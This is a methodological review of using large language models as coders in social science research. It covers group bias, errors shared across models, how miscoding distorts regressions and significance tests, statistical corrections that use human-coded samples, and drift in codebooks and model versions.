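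An ordinary validation sample could also miss a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose a team checks 100 texts from each of two groups, and the model's true error rate is 20% for both. The error rates in the sample could easily differ by up to 11 points by chance alone, so the check would miss effects as small as those of changing names. The team could run a more sensitive check by rewriting a few hundred of its own texts in another dialect or with other names and having the model code both versions, because everything else stays the same.

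*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual annotators on three datasets about irony, sarcasm and hate speech. None of 21 tests found that the model's error rate differed significantly between demographic groups of annotators. This suggests that the model's labels didn't match one group of annotators better than another, but it doesn't show whether the model misread some groups of speakers.

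None of these experiments varied the speaker's politics or the language of the text while keeping the content the same. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues saw no general difficulty with Dutch, although the models did not understand "OK", a common Dutch abbreviation for an operating theatre.

### Errors that models share

One apparent remedy is to have several models code each text and take the majority answer. If three coders are each wrong on 20% of texts and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them err:

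3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error rate falls from 20% to about 10%. If all three are wrong on the same texts, the rate stays at 20% even though they agree perfectly.

Two copies of one model are close to this worst case. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two GPT-4o mini coders separately coded classroom dialogue, human rights cases, survey answers about music, and medical abstracts. They then discussed their disagreements for up to three rounds. When they reached agreement, they wrote a new rule for similar cases, and afterwards they recoded everything. Their kappa with each other exceeded 0.85 for every code, but their F1 against the reference labels averaged 0.68 and fell as low as 0.31.

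Even the average may overstate the models' performance. Kim and Mitchell removed texts from the more common class before calculating F1. If that left equal numbers of texts with and without each code, a coder that applied every code to every text would have scored 0.67.

A shared mistake could become a rule through these discussions. One survey code, "Person", applied when a respondent associated a piece of music with a person. In one discussion, a coder insisted twice that the code also required "emotional resonance" with that person, which the definition does not mention. If the other copy accepts a requirement like that, the pair will write it into their instructions and apply it consistently.

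Kim and Mitchell found that the final coding tended to be more accurate for codes that the coders had argued about longer and on which they had settled fewer of their disagreements. They think long arguments clarify what a code does and doesn't cover. The relationships were weak and the experiment did not vary the length of the arguments, so this is only a possible explanation. Kim and Mitchell observed that the model coders asked far fewer questions than people do in such discussions. A human colleague could have ended the argument over emotional resonance immediately by asking where the codebook mentions it.

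Giving the copies different personas doesn't solve the problem. Borchers (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, tested six language models by having groups of model coders discuss segments of dialogue. Some groups mixed neutral, assertive and empathetic personas. With four of the six models, the mixed groups took longer to agree than groups with a single persona, but mixing personas did not reliably make the coding more accurate. In most conditions, a single model coder did at least as well as the group.

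Requiring models from different companies to agree is a better check, but it only catches mistakes they don't share. In the Dutch articles, van den Berkmortel and colleagues found only two sentences that both GPT-5 and Gemini had clearly miscoded, so this rule would have removed most of the other obvious mistakes. It would have done little about the dialect errors in Törnberg's experiment, where nearly all of the 19 models, from nine organisations, erred in the same direction. But the gap for professional tone ranged from 14 to 99 points across models, so choosing the least affected model would have helped more there than taking a vote.

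## What coding errors do to a study's conclusions

A comparison between groups, such as whether women express mistrust of doctors more often than men, can be wrong even if the model codes nearly every text correctly, because the result also depends on which texts it miscodes.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated study of a new antibiotic. Yang and Wang generated 10,000 patient records, some of which mentioned a side effect. They set the drug's true effect on side effects at 1.0, expressed as a coefficient in a logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to other variables. Three imaginary coders then labelled the records.

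| Coder | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| B | Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the new drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| C | Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the new drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Coder A's random errors make the estimated effect smaller. Coders B and C are more accurate than A and almost equally accurate, but B makes the drug look much safer than it is and C makes it look more harmful. These are extreme cases, since B misses side effects 25 times as often in one group as in the other.

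Coding errors also make results look more certain than they are. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which a coder was right on 90% of texts, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Coding more texts makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

### Two published studies with the human coders replaced

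Yang and Wang also re-analysed two published studies, using eight open models in place of the original coders. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils in first and second grade. Human raters' scores for the pupils' argumentative essays gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores all gave a positive effect too, but the estimates were smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35.

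Yang and Wang emphasise the spread between models, but every model's scores also produced a smaller estimated effect than the human raters' scores did. Noisy scoring could explain this, and so could a tendency to mark down the essays of pupils who had taken the programme. Agreement with the human raters was a poor guide to the size of the estimate. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave a fairly modest estimate, while Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the largest of any model.

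The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news. Crowd workers' labels had suggested that it does. Some of the models reproduced that finding, but two of the eight reversed it, with officials appearing more often in bad news. Two models with opposite results disagreed on half of the news items, so they were probably applying different criteria for attributing news to an official. A small human-coded sample would have exposed the problem before the analysis.

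### Conclusions from 37 coding tasks

Two studies can't show how common such failures are, but Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They first reviewed 93 papers that tested language models on social science coding or gave advice about it. Of these, 85 recommended using the models, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address validation. Only four of the 93 explicitly warned that coding errors could lead to false conclusions in a later analysis.

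Baumann and colleagues then had 18 models redo 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets, with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human codes and again with each set of model codes, and called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The two analyses can conflict in four ways, shown here with invented figures.

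| Error | With human codes | With model codes |
|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | A significant difference |
| Type II (missed effect) | A significant difference | No significant difference |
| Type S (wrong sign) | Conservatives significantly more right-wing | Labour significantly more right-wing |
| Type M (wrong magnitude) | Conservatives ahead by 20 points | Conservatives ahead by 30 points |

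The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families. The next table compares three of them with labels assigned at random.

| Coder | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rate for hypotheses where the human codes show no difference and the error rate for those where they show one. For GPT-4o, that is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%. This excludes Type M errors, which are errors in the size of an effect. Even when GPT-4o found a significant effect in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

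The large models missed far fewer real effects than the smallest ones, but they were no better at avoiding false positives. The false positive (Type I) rate was between 26% and 33% for all 18 models.

The 31% figure is easy to overinterpret because Baumann and colleagues treat the result from the human codes as the truth. If the human codes give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's codes give 0.06, they count a Type II error, even though the two analyses barely differ. A second team of human coders would also have reversed some conclusions, but the study doesn't measure how many. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their reference results are uncertain and report that their estimates remained largely stable when they allowed for this. Like Gilardi and colleagues, they also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which excluded many of the hard cases.

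### Which conclusions are most at risk

Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the human codes gave a p-value just above 0.05, the model codes produced a false positive in close to 70% of cases. Some of this is unavoidable, since a few changed labels can change whether a borderline result is significant. But error rates remained substantial far from the threshold, so a very small p-value doesn't guarantee that a finding based on model codes is real.

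Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to see what predicted wrong conclusions. It explained only 15% of the variance. Of that explained variance, differences between tasks accounted for 21%, the model's F1 for 8%, and prompt choices for less than 1%. "Prompt choices" meant only whether the prompt included examples and how detailed it was, and any effect a better prompt had by raising F1 was counted under F1.

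Although no style of prompt was reliably safer, changing the model or rewording the prompt could still reverse a particular finding. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human codes showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of those where the human codes did show a difference, some combination reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses without a real difference. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only the one that gave the hoped-for result can easily publish a false finding without meaning to.

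Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between agreement among the human annotators and the risk of a wrong conclusion. They advise researchers not to infer from high human agreement that a model can code safely. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. They had removed disputed texts, which guaranteed perfect agreement on most of the tasks compared and left only a handful with lower values.

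### Newer models

All 18 models are now at least a year old, and there doesn't seem to be a full rerun of the 37 tasks on the models of 2026. The closest test is by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They gave 20 models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, two questions with known answers:

- How many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 did an AI write? The answer is presumably none, since the reviews predate public chatbots.
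- In how many of 100 pairs of food diaries did the person eat fewer calories on the second day? The answer is 49.

Thomas and colleagues ran each model with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. They recorded a false effect when the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

Seemingly trivial choices still affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of the reviews to AI when it read them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it read them in batches of ten. The five newest models did better, attributing less than 3% of the reviews to AI with every combination that gave usable answers.

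On the diaries, about a quarter of the combinations passed the 53% threshold, including most of the usable ones for GPT-5.5. But with 100 pairs, a result has to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two combinations did, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models can still produce false effects, but this test is too small and too different from Baumann and colleagues' to show whether the 31% rate has fallen.

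Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their full procedure in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. For the models they studied, the average wait would have been about two weeks. When a combination had produced a false effect on one model, it did not do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

On the diaries, 27% of the false effects recurred with the next model, close to the 24% of all combinations that produced a false effect in the first place. The next model was therefore about as likely to produce a false effect as any other combination. The procedure stops researchers from picking a convenient model and prompt, but it doesn't make the codes more accurate.

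### Correcting a percentage with 200 human codes

A team can correct for a model's errors if people also code a random sample of the texts. Suppose a model codes a very large collection of interview excerpts for mistrust of doctors, and a person codes a random 200 of them. Their codes differ in the same proportions as in the earlier table of 1,000 excerpts, so the model finds mistrust in 10% of excerpts and the person in 5%.

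The simplest correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The team takes the model's percentage for the whole collection and subtracts the amount by which the model's percentage exceeds the person's in the sample they both coded. In a typical sample of 200 excerpts, the model marks 20 and the person marks 10, a difference of 5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the model's 10% for the whole collection gives a corrected estimate of 5%.

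This estimate depends on which 200 excerpts the team happens to draw. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, comes from the disagreements. The model and the person disagree on 7% of excerpts and their rates differ by 5 points, so the standard error is

√[(0.07 − 0.05²) / 200] = 1.8 percentage points

If the team ignored the model and used only the 200 human codes, the standard error would be

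√[(0.05 × 0.95) / 200] = 1.5 percentage points

The correction removes the bias, but the team would have got a more precise answer without the model. The solution is to give the model's codes less weight. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) sets out a general form of the estimate, which amounts to

person's rate in the sample + w × (model's rate in the collection − model's rate in the sample)

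A weight (w) of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. *PPI++* (2023) provides a way to calculate the best weight from the data. According to the table, the person found mistrust in 40% of the excerpts that the model marked and in 1.1% of those it didn't. In this example, the best weight is the difference between these two rates, 0.39.

This helps when the sample is unlucky. Suppose the 200 excerpts contain too much mistrust, so that the person marks 6.5% of them and the model marks 13%. The model marks only 10% of the whole collection, so the team can tell that the sample is unusual. The plain correction subtracts the full 3-point difference between the model's two rates from the person's 6.5%, which overshoots and gives 3.5%. With a weight of 0.39, the team subtracts only 1.2 points and gets 5.3%.

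| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model codes only | 10% | Close to 0 |
| 200 human codes only | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Plain correction | 5% | 1.8 points |
| Correction with a weight of 0.39 | 5% | 1.3 points |

To get a standard error of 1.3 points from human codes alone, the team would need about 280 of them. By using the model, the team avoided coding about 80 excerpts, a modest saving for a very large number of model codes. In general, adding the model's codes to n human codes gives the same precision as n / (1 − r²) human codes alone, where r is the correlation between the model's codes and the person's, here 0.54. With a model that found 90% of the person's cases and wrongly marked only 1% of the other excerpts, the same 200 human codes would give the precision of about 740.

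The team may also gain precision by keeping the model's probabilities instead of reducing them to yes-or-no labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that this choice can materially affect the efficiency of corrected regressions.

### Correcting comparisons between groups

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues proposed, extends the idea to regressions. It replaces each yes-or-no code with a corrected number. For a text that nobody has coded by hand, this is simply a prediction of the human code, based on the model's code and other information about the text. For a text that a person has coded, it is

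prediction + (human code − prediction) / probability that the text was chosen for human coding

If the collection has 10,000 excerpts, each had a 2% chance of being among the 200. The prediction for an excerpt the model marked is 0.40. If the person agrees, the corrected number is 0.40 + 0.60 / 0.02 = 30.4. If the person disagrees, it is 0.40 − 0.40 / 0.02 = −19.6. Neither number makes sense as a code for one excerpt, but each human-coded excerpt stands in for 50, and the errors cancel out on average. If the model over-codes mistrust only when women speak, the human-coded excerpts from women bring the women's average back down. The researchers then run their regression on the corrected numbers.

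Poor predictions widen the confidence interval but don't bias the result, provided the sample is large enough. The method does require that every text had a known, nonzero chance of being coded by a human. A team that has people check only the texts on which models disagree breaks this rule.

The chance that a person codes a text can vary between texts, however. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) use a method called confidence-driven inference, which relies on the model's stated confidence to send people more of the texts it is likely to have miscoded. For example, a team might choose 10% of the doubtful texts and 1% of the others, then count each chosen doubtful text 10 times and each of the other chosen texts 100 times to correct for the uneven selection. On tasks about politeness, stance and bias, the method reduced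 the number of human codes needed by over 25%. If the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, as with some of the models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested, the team saves less work but the estimate stays valid.

Researchers can apply these corrections with free software. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes tutorials for two packages, ppi_py and dsl.

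### How much human coding a correction saves

Egami and colleagues tested their method on existing datasets, using Flan-UL2, an older open model. They used 100 human codes and the model's codes for about 500 texts to estimate how common each category was. The table gives the typical error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Task | Model accuracy | Model codes only | 100 human codes only | Corrected |
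|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Figurative language | 64% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Empathy | 40% | 24.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The correction prevented very large errors, but so did using the human codes alone. The model's codes added nothing for empathy, but for misinformation they made 100 human codes about as useful as 135.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning on regressions with four datasets and four model coders, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, both methods came closer to the full human-coded result than a small set of expert codes alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did better, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert codes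 alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes.

*LUCID* (2026) reports a much larger gain for labels of the steps in language models' mathematical reasoning. With 200 expert labels, the correction cut the error in the regression coefficients more than sevenfold. The advantage disappeared by about 1,200 labels. For a simple percentage, a sevenfold gain would require a correlation of about 0.99 between the model and the experts, so the regression on 200 labels alone was probably unstable.

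*LUCID* also found that standard errors tripled when the calculation accounted for steps belonging to the same problem. Similarly, 200 interview excerpts from ten people contain less information than 200 excerpts from 200 people, and a calculation that treats the ten people's excerpts as independent will overstate the precision of the result.

Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic about corrections. They compared 21 ways of combining human and model codes. Replacing some of the model's codes with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Corrections lowered that rate substantially, and confidence-driven inference brought it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human codes. But the corrections also raised the share of real effects that the analyses missed, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 randomly chosen human codes and no model codes gave a false positive rate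 of about 10%. With 1,000 human codes and no model codes, the overall risk of error was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

The false positive rate with 100 human codes is low partly because such a small sample can detect little. Random labels also produced few false positives in this study, and they missed 93% of real effects. Human codes are far better than random labels because they are unbiased relative to the reference, but a team with only 100 of them will still miss many real differences.

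Corrections did worse than 1,000 human codes alone, which is surprising because a well-chosen weight should prevent that in large samples. One possible reason is that the human codes could cover up to 70% of a dataset, leaving few texts that only the model had coded. A team with 1,000 human codes and a million uncoded posts has more to gain from a correction than this comparison suggests.

### When the human codes are wrong

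All of these methods correct the model's codes towards the human ones. Suppose the person in the mistrust example applies the code too cautiously, and a careful expert would find mistrust in 7% of excerpts. The model's 10% is then 3 points too high, and the corrected 5% is 2 points too low. If the expert would have found mistrust in 9%, the correction would make the estimate worse, moving it from 1 point too high to 4 points too low.

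Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured how coding errors bias an estimate, using about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They estimated how much less often logged-in editors make personal attacks, and treated the combined judgement of a separate panel of crowd workers as the truth. With an automated classifier's labels, the coefficient was off by 0.39 from the reference value of −1.42. Correcting those labels with the majority label from two crowd coders still left an error of 0.33, because a majority vote can't remove mistakes that the coders share.

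Chew and Williams propose a second layer of correction. Two people code a random 10% of the texts, and an expert rules on about a quarter of those, mostly ones on which the two coders disagree. The expert must also review some on which they agree, or their shared mistakes will go unnoticed. The expert's rulings correct the human codes, which in turn correct the model's. On the Wikipedia comments, this reduced the error in the coefficient to about 0.01. The method was also somewhat more precise than using the expert's rulings without the other human codes. This test used the panel's judgement as the expert's rulings, so the expert was right by definition, whereas a real expert's mistakes would carry through to the result.

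Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, try to correct for models' coding errors without using human codes. If three or more models make unrelated mistakes, researchers can use the pattern of agreement between them to estimate how often each one is wrong and correct for it. The models may find the same texts difficult, as long as measured features such as length or writing style account for it. Assuming that their mistakes are otherwise unrelated is a strong assumption, given that nearly all of the models in Törnberg's experiment misjudged dialect in the same direction. Egami and Shin provide statistical checks for this assumption and regard their method as a complement to human coding, for projects where reliable human codes are too expensive or difficult to obtain.

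No correction can help if the code is badly defined. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, describe a political scientist who asks a model to find protests without saying what counts as one, and gets plausible labels back. In their simulations, neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction removed the resulting bias.

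## How codebooks, coders and models change during a project

Suppose a team codes 500 interviews in spring and another 500 in autumn, and 20% of the speakers in each batch express mistrust of doctors. Over the summer, the team broadens its definition of mistrust to include wariness of health insurers, which would add six percentage points in either batch. If the coders apply the new definition only to the autumn interviews, the team will report that mistrust rose from 20% to 26%, even though attitudes were the same in both batches.

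Drift is a change over time in what a code means in practice. It can come from a revision of the written codebook, but it can also happen without one. Human coders may develop a shared understanding that departs from the text, or the team may switch to another model or reword its prompt. The team can identify what a revision changed if it keeps the old version, but a change in the coders' understanding usually goes unrecorded, and a company can change a hosted model without telling its users.

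### Unwritten rules

Hunter (2025) published a codebook for statements about the outcomes of European Council summits. Coders use it to decide whether the speaker claims credit for their own government, shares credit with the EU or partner governments, shifts blame, or only describes what happened. After several rounds of training and refinement, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, contrast this with a later test in which independent coders, working from only the published codebook, reached about 0.43.

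Practice may account for some of that gap, since the original coders had worked through many such statements together. But the published text also contains conflicting rules. One clarification treats statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while guidance elsewhere allows a statement about the future to count as giving credit. Coders who trained together could have settled this in a meeting, but outsiders had to guess which rule applied.

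The two alphas don't show that the original team's understanding of the codes shifted over time, because the team could have settled on that understanding before it coded the first statement. To check for a shift, coders can recode texts from months earlier without looking at their old codes. Having an outsider code using only the written codebook instead tests whether the codebook still describes what the team does.

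### Auditing the codebook

A model prompted with the published codebook is in much the same position as those outsiders. Tai and Li propose an audit to find out whether its disagreements with the trained team come from the model, the text of the codebook or the team's own labels:

1. Run the model on a development sample and calculate precision, recall and F1 for each code. Pick out the code with the lowest F1, if it is clearly below the next lowest, and the code with the largest gap between precision and recall, if that gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.
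2. Tabulate which codes the model confuses with which.
3. For each major confusion, read five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook and decide where the error came from.
4. Rewrite an entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of the cases reviewed. Make the changes one at a time.
5. Test each version on separate texts that played no part in the diagnosis, with the same model, prompt and settings.

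The third step needs the most judgement. It sorts disagreements into four kinds, shown here with invented examples from the PrEP interviews.

| Source of the disagreement | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model assigns distrust, which requires a bad experience, to a speaker who describes none | Improve the prompt or the model |
| Reference label | The team coded two nearly identical remarks differently | Report the problem with the labels |
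| Codebook defect | A definition contradicts one of its own examples | Rewrite the entry |
| Undecided concept | No rule covers insurers, and either choice would change what the study measures | Leave the entry alone and refer the question to the researchers |

Tai and Li tried the audit, with Llama 3.3 70B as the coding model, on Hunter's codebook and on one that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. In the Pakistan reports, the model did worst on "other", with an F1 of 0.40 on the development sample. It coded 30% of the "other" cases as assassinations. The codebook defined "other" mostly by what it excluded, and its entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Tai and Li stated what counts as "other" and limited assassination to reports indicating that someone had deliberately singled out the victim.

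They did not revise the definition of another weak code, government attacks on civilians. The model found only 46% of these attacks, but the reference labels were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were sometimes labeled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. A new definition might have raised agreement with those labels without improving the coding.

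With Hunter's codebook, the model used "descriptive" too often. Of the 70 statements it coded that way, 29 had a different reference label. Tai and Li traced this to the conflict over "must" and "should". They rewrote the rule so that a statement with either word is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. The table shows F1 on the held-out texts.

| Codebook | Code | Original | Revised |
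|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Political violence | Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Political violence | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Summit statements | Credit-sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| Summit statements | Credit-claiming | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| Summit statements | Blame-shifting | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| Summit statements | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |

Results for the riot code improved although nobody had edited it, because the model had been coding some riots as "other". Revising one codebook entry can therefore change the counts for neighbouring codes, and a team that recodes only the texts under the revised code will miss those changes. The gain for assassination could be due to chance, and the figure for blame-shifting is based on only 21 statements.

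The results for Hunter's codebook may also look better than they would in use, because Tai and Li drew roughly equal numbers of statements for the three larger codes, while 60.5% of the full collection is descriptive. The revised rule makes the model miss more descriptive statements, so it could lower the share of the collection that the model codes correctly.

Higher F1 doesn't show that the new wording captures the concept better. Tai and Li would regard having people code independently with both versions as a stronger test. For Hunter's codebook, such a test could show whether the new rule raises the 0.43 that outsiders achieved.

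The audit needs fairly little data. When Tai and Li repeated the diagnosis with only 20 texts per code, "other" was still the weakest code in 96% of 200 random draws, and the excess of "descriptive" codes appeared in all 200.

When a team uses a model to find problems in a codebook, the rewritten codebook may suit only that model. The changes to the Pakistan codebook also improved results for Gemma 4 31B. For the summit statements, Gemma performed worst on credit-sharing, so Tai and Li wrote a separate revision for that model. This revision raised Gemma's F1 for credit-sharing by 0.044, but it lowered Llama's F1 by 0.029 for credit-sharing and by 0.054 for credit-claiming. A team that changes models may therefore have to audit its codebook again.

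### When a new definition doesn't change the codes

Revising a code's definition only works if the model applies that definition. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) found reasons to doubt that models always do. They were concerned that a model may instead rely on what the code's name usually means. For example, one project counts rallies in support of a politician as protests, while another explicitly excludes them. A model that relies on the word "protest" would code these rallies the same way for both projects.

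To test this, they replaced the names in the Pakistan codebook with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, and kept the definitions. A coder who used only the definitions would make the same decisions. In a harder version, they attached each name to a different definition, so that the right answer for a riot might be "assassination". Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse on both tests.

These tests are a little unfair, because category names help careful human coders too, and scrambled names would confuse almost anyone. Another of Halterman and Keith's tests is less open to this objection. They added a rule that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to documents. They tried all four combinations of original and altered rules and documents, and the models often got at least one wrong.

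Mistral also failed to follow real exclusion rules. A codebook for party manifestos states that its code for expanding welfare "excludes education", but Mistral applied the code to a sentence supporting education funding. Halterman and Keith stripped out most of the Pakistan codebook for one comparison, and Mistral then did better with the codes' names alone than with names and definitions. It still did best with the complete codebook, so the explanations were of some use.

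In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on a codebook for news about who did what to whom. The codebook counts announcing a hunger strike as a threat, carrying one out as a protest, and ending one as a concession. The models had a mean F1 of 0.457 with code names alone and 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But when the researchers reversed the order of the entries, 21.2% of the codes they assigned changed, even though the names and definitions stayed the same. Inserting a new code or alphabetizing the list could therefore change a team's results unintentionally. The researchers also tried neutral and swapped names, but some of the original names remained elsewhere in the prompt, so those results can't isolate the effect of the name.

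Evidence from content moderation suggests that definitions only partly determine how models label data. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models label toxic posts, first with only the name of the task. Adding definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors. Models whose own explanation of toxicity resembled a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. When the models received a definition from a different dataset, their labels shifted but their stated confidence did not fall. A team is therefore unlikely to learn from confidence scores that a model is working from the wrong definition.

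All of these experiments used models from 2023 to early 2025, and most were small. The problem may be less serious in stronger models. When Tai and Li replaced the names in Hunter's codebook with codes such as L001, Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as before. But in the Pakistan codebook, it did better on "other" when it had the name.

Suppose a team revises the mistrust code to exclude fears about side effects. To check whether its own model follows the change, the team can run both versions of the codebook on the same 100 texts and read the ones whose codes should have changed. If the model still codes Marcus's remark about liver cancer as mistrust, the revision has not taken effect, and a narrower name such as "mistrust of doctors' motives" might work better than adding another sentence to the definition.

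### Criteria that change during grading

People often can't say exactly what they are looking for until they have read some of the material. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of how developers evaluate language model outputs. Grading outputs helped the developers revise their criteria, which they did rapidly. Shankar and colleagues compared them to teachers who update a marking scheme as they come across common mistakes. Because the criteria depend partly on the outputs people have seen, people may revise them again when they use a new model or prompt.

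*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that participants in a later study also refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It raises the question of whether they had worked out what they wanted or were reacting to quirks of the examples they saw. Similar changes occurred in the study when language models wrote the criteria, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss. Researchers could test it by freezing the revised criteria and applying them to new outputs. If a criterion written after reading ten outputs rarely applies to the next hundred, it was probably a reaction to those first ten.

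A team that changes its codes while reading does not create a false trend if it goes back to the earlier texts, as Simon and colleagues did. The same applies to a developer who changes a rubric halfway through labelling training data. When going back, the team can also remove codes that have become too broad or duplicate one another, as happened when Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale let a model build its own codebook.

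### When the model changes

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that companies can update or retire a model without notice, which may make it impossible to repeat an earlier evaluation. They were writing about models that judge search results, and recommend repeatedly checking such models against people. They give no measurements of drift to support the warning.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured differences between model versions. They showed six models descriptions of two clothing businesses and asked each model 20 times which business was more likely to succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the children's clothing business in 15% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 in 80%. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% of the time. GPT-4o and o4-mini chose it equally often.

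The shift between the two Claude models is very large and shows that a new version can reverse a judgement. But it concerns a single pair of descriptions and a question with no codebook and no known answer, so it is weak evidence of how many codes would change across a thousand interviews with clear definitions.

Changes to the prompt had effects of a similar size in the same experiment. When Camuffo and colleagues asked for the view of an environmental activist instead of an investor, the result moved by 69 percentage points. Some change is reasonable there, because the question is different. But moving the phrase about the investor's viewpoint to the end of the sentence, which kept the meaning the same, still shifted the result by 8 to 28 points compared with other wordings.

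A model's output can vary even when nothing has changed. Over 100 identical requests, the probability that GPT-4o assigned to the children's business ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and Camuffo and colleagues report the same range at a temperature of 0. A team comparing two versions should therefore run the old one twice. If 3% of its codes differ between those runs, a 4% difference between the old and new versions is very weak evidence that the update changed the coding.

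*Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* describes a project that changed models partway through. The researchers first used Claude 3 Sonnet to propose labels for short exchanges between teachers and an AI platform. When Claude 3.5 Haiku became available, they used it to apply the preliminary codebook to 11,539 further exchanges. They argue that the change did not threaten the analysis, because people decided what entered the codebook.

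That is a fair defence of the codes they kept, but a weaker one for codes that neither model proposed, since reviewers could easily overlook those. The researchers also decided which codes to merge or remove partly by how often they appeared in the model's output, so a code that Haiku tended to miss was more likely to be dropped. The later human coding, which produced the five added codes, was a better safeguard. The published frequencies came from the human-coded messages, so the change of model could not create a false trend in them.

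### Recoding a fixed sample

Camuffo and colleagues propose that a team set aside a frozen audit set, a fixed sample of texts that the model codes again whenever the model, its version or its settings change. They suggest about 100 texts, of which 60% are clear cases, 30% borderline and 10% unusual. If possible, two people also code the texts and settle their differences. The team then calculates kappa between the model's codes and these human labels before and after the change. Under the proposal, a difference in kappa below 0.05 is acceptable. The team investigates a difference between 0.05 and 0.10, and stops or returns to the old model if the difference is larger.

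The paper's figures for such drift, such as a fall in kappa from 0.68 to 0.52 after a switch from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, appear to be illustrations. They come from a log template and worked examples, and Camuffo and colleagues present no data to support them. The paper also describes its example project on company earnings calls in two ways, with 500 transcripts and one scale in one place and 200 transcripts and four scales in another.

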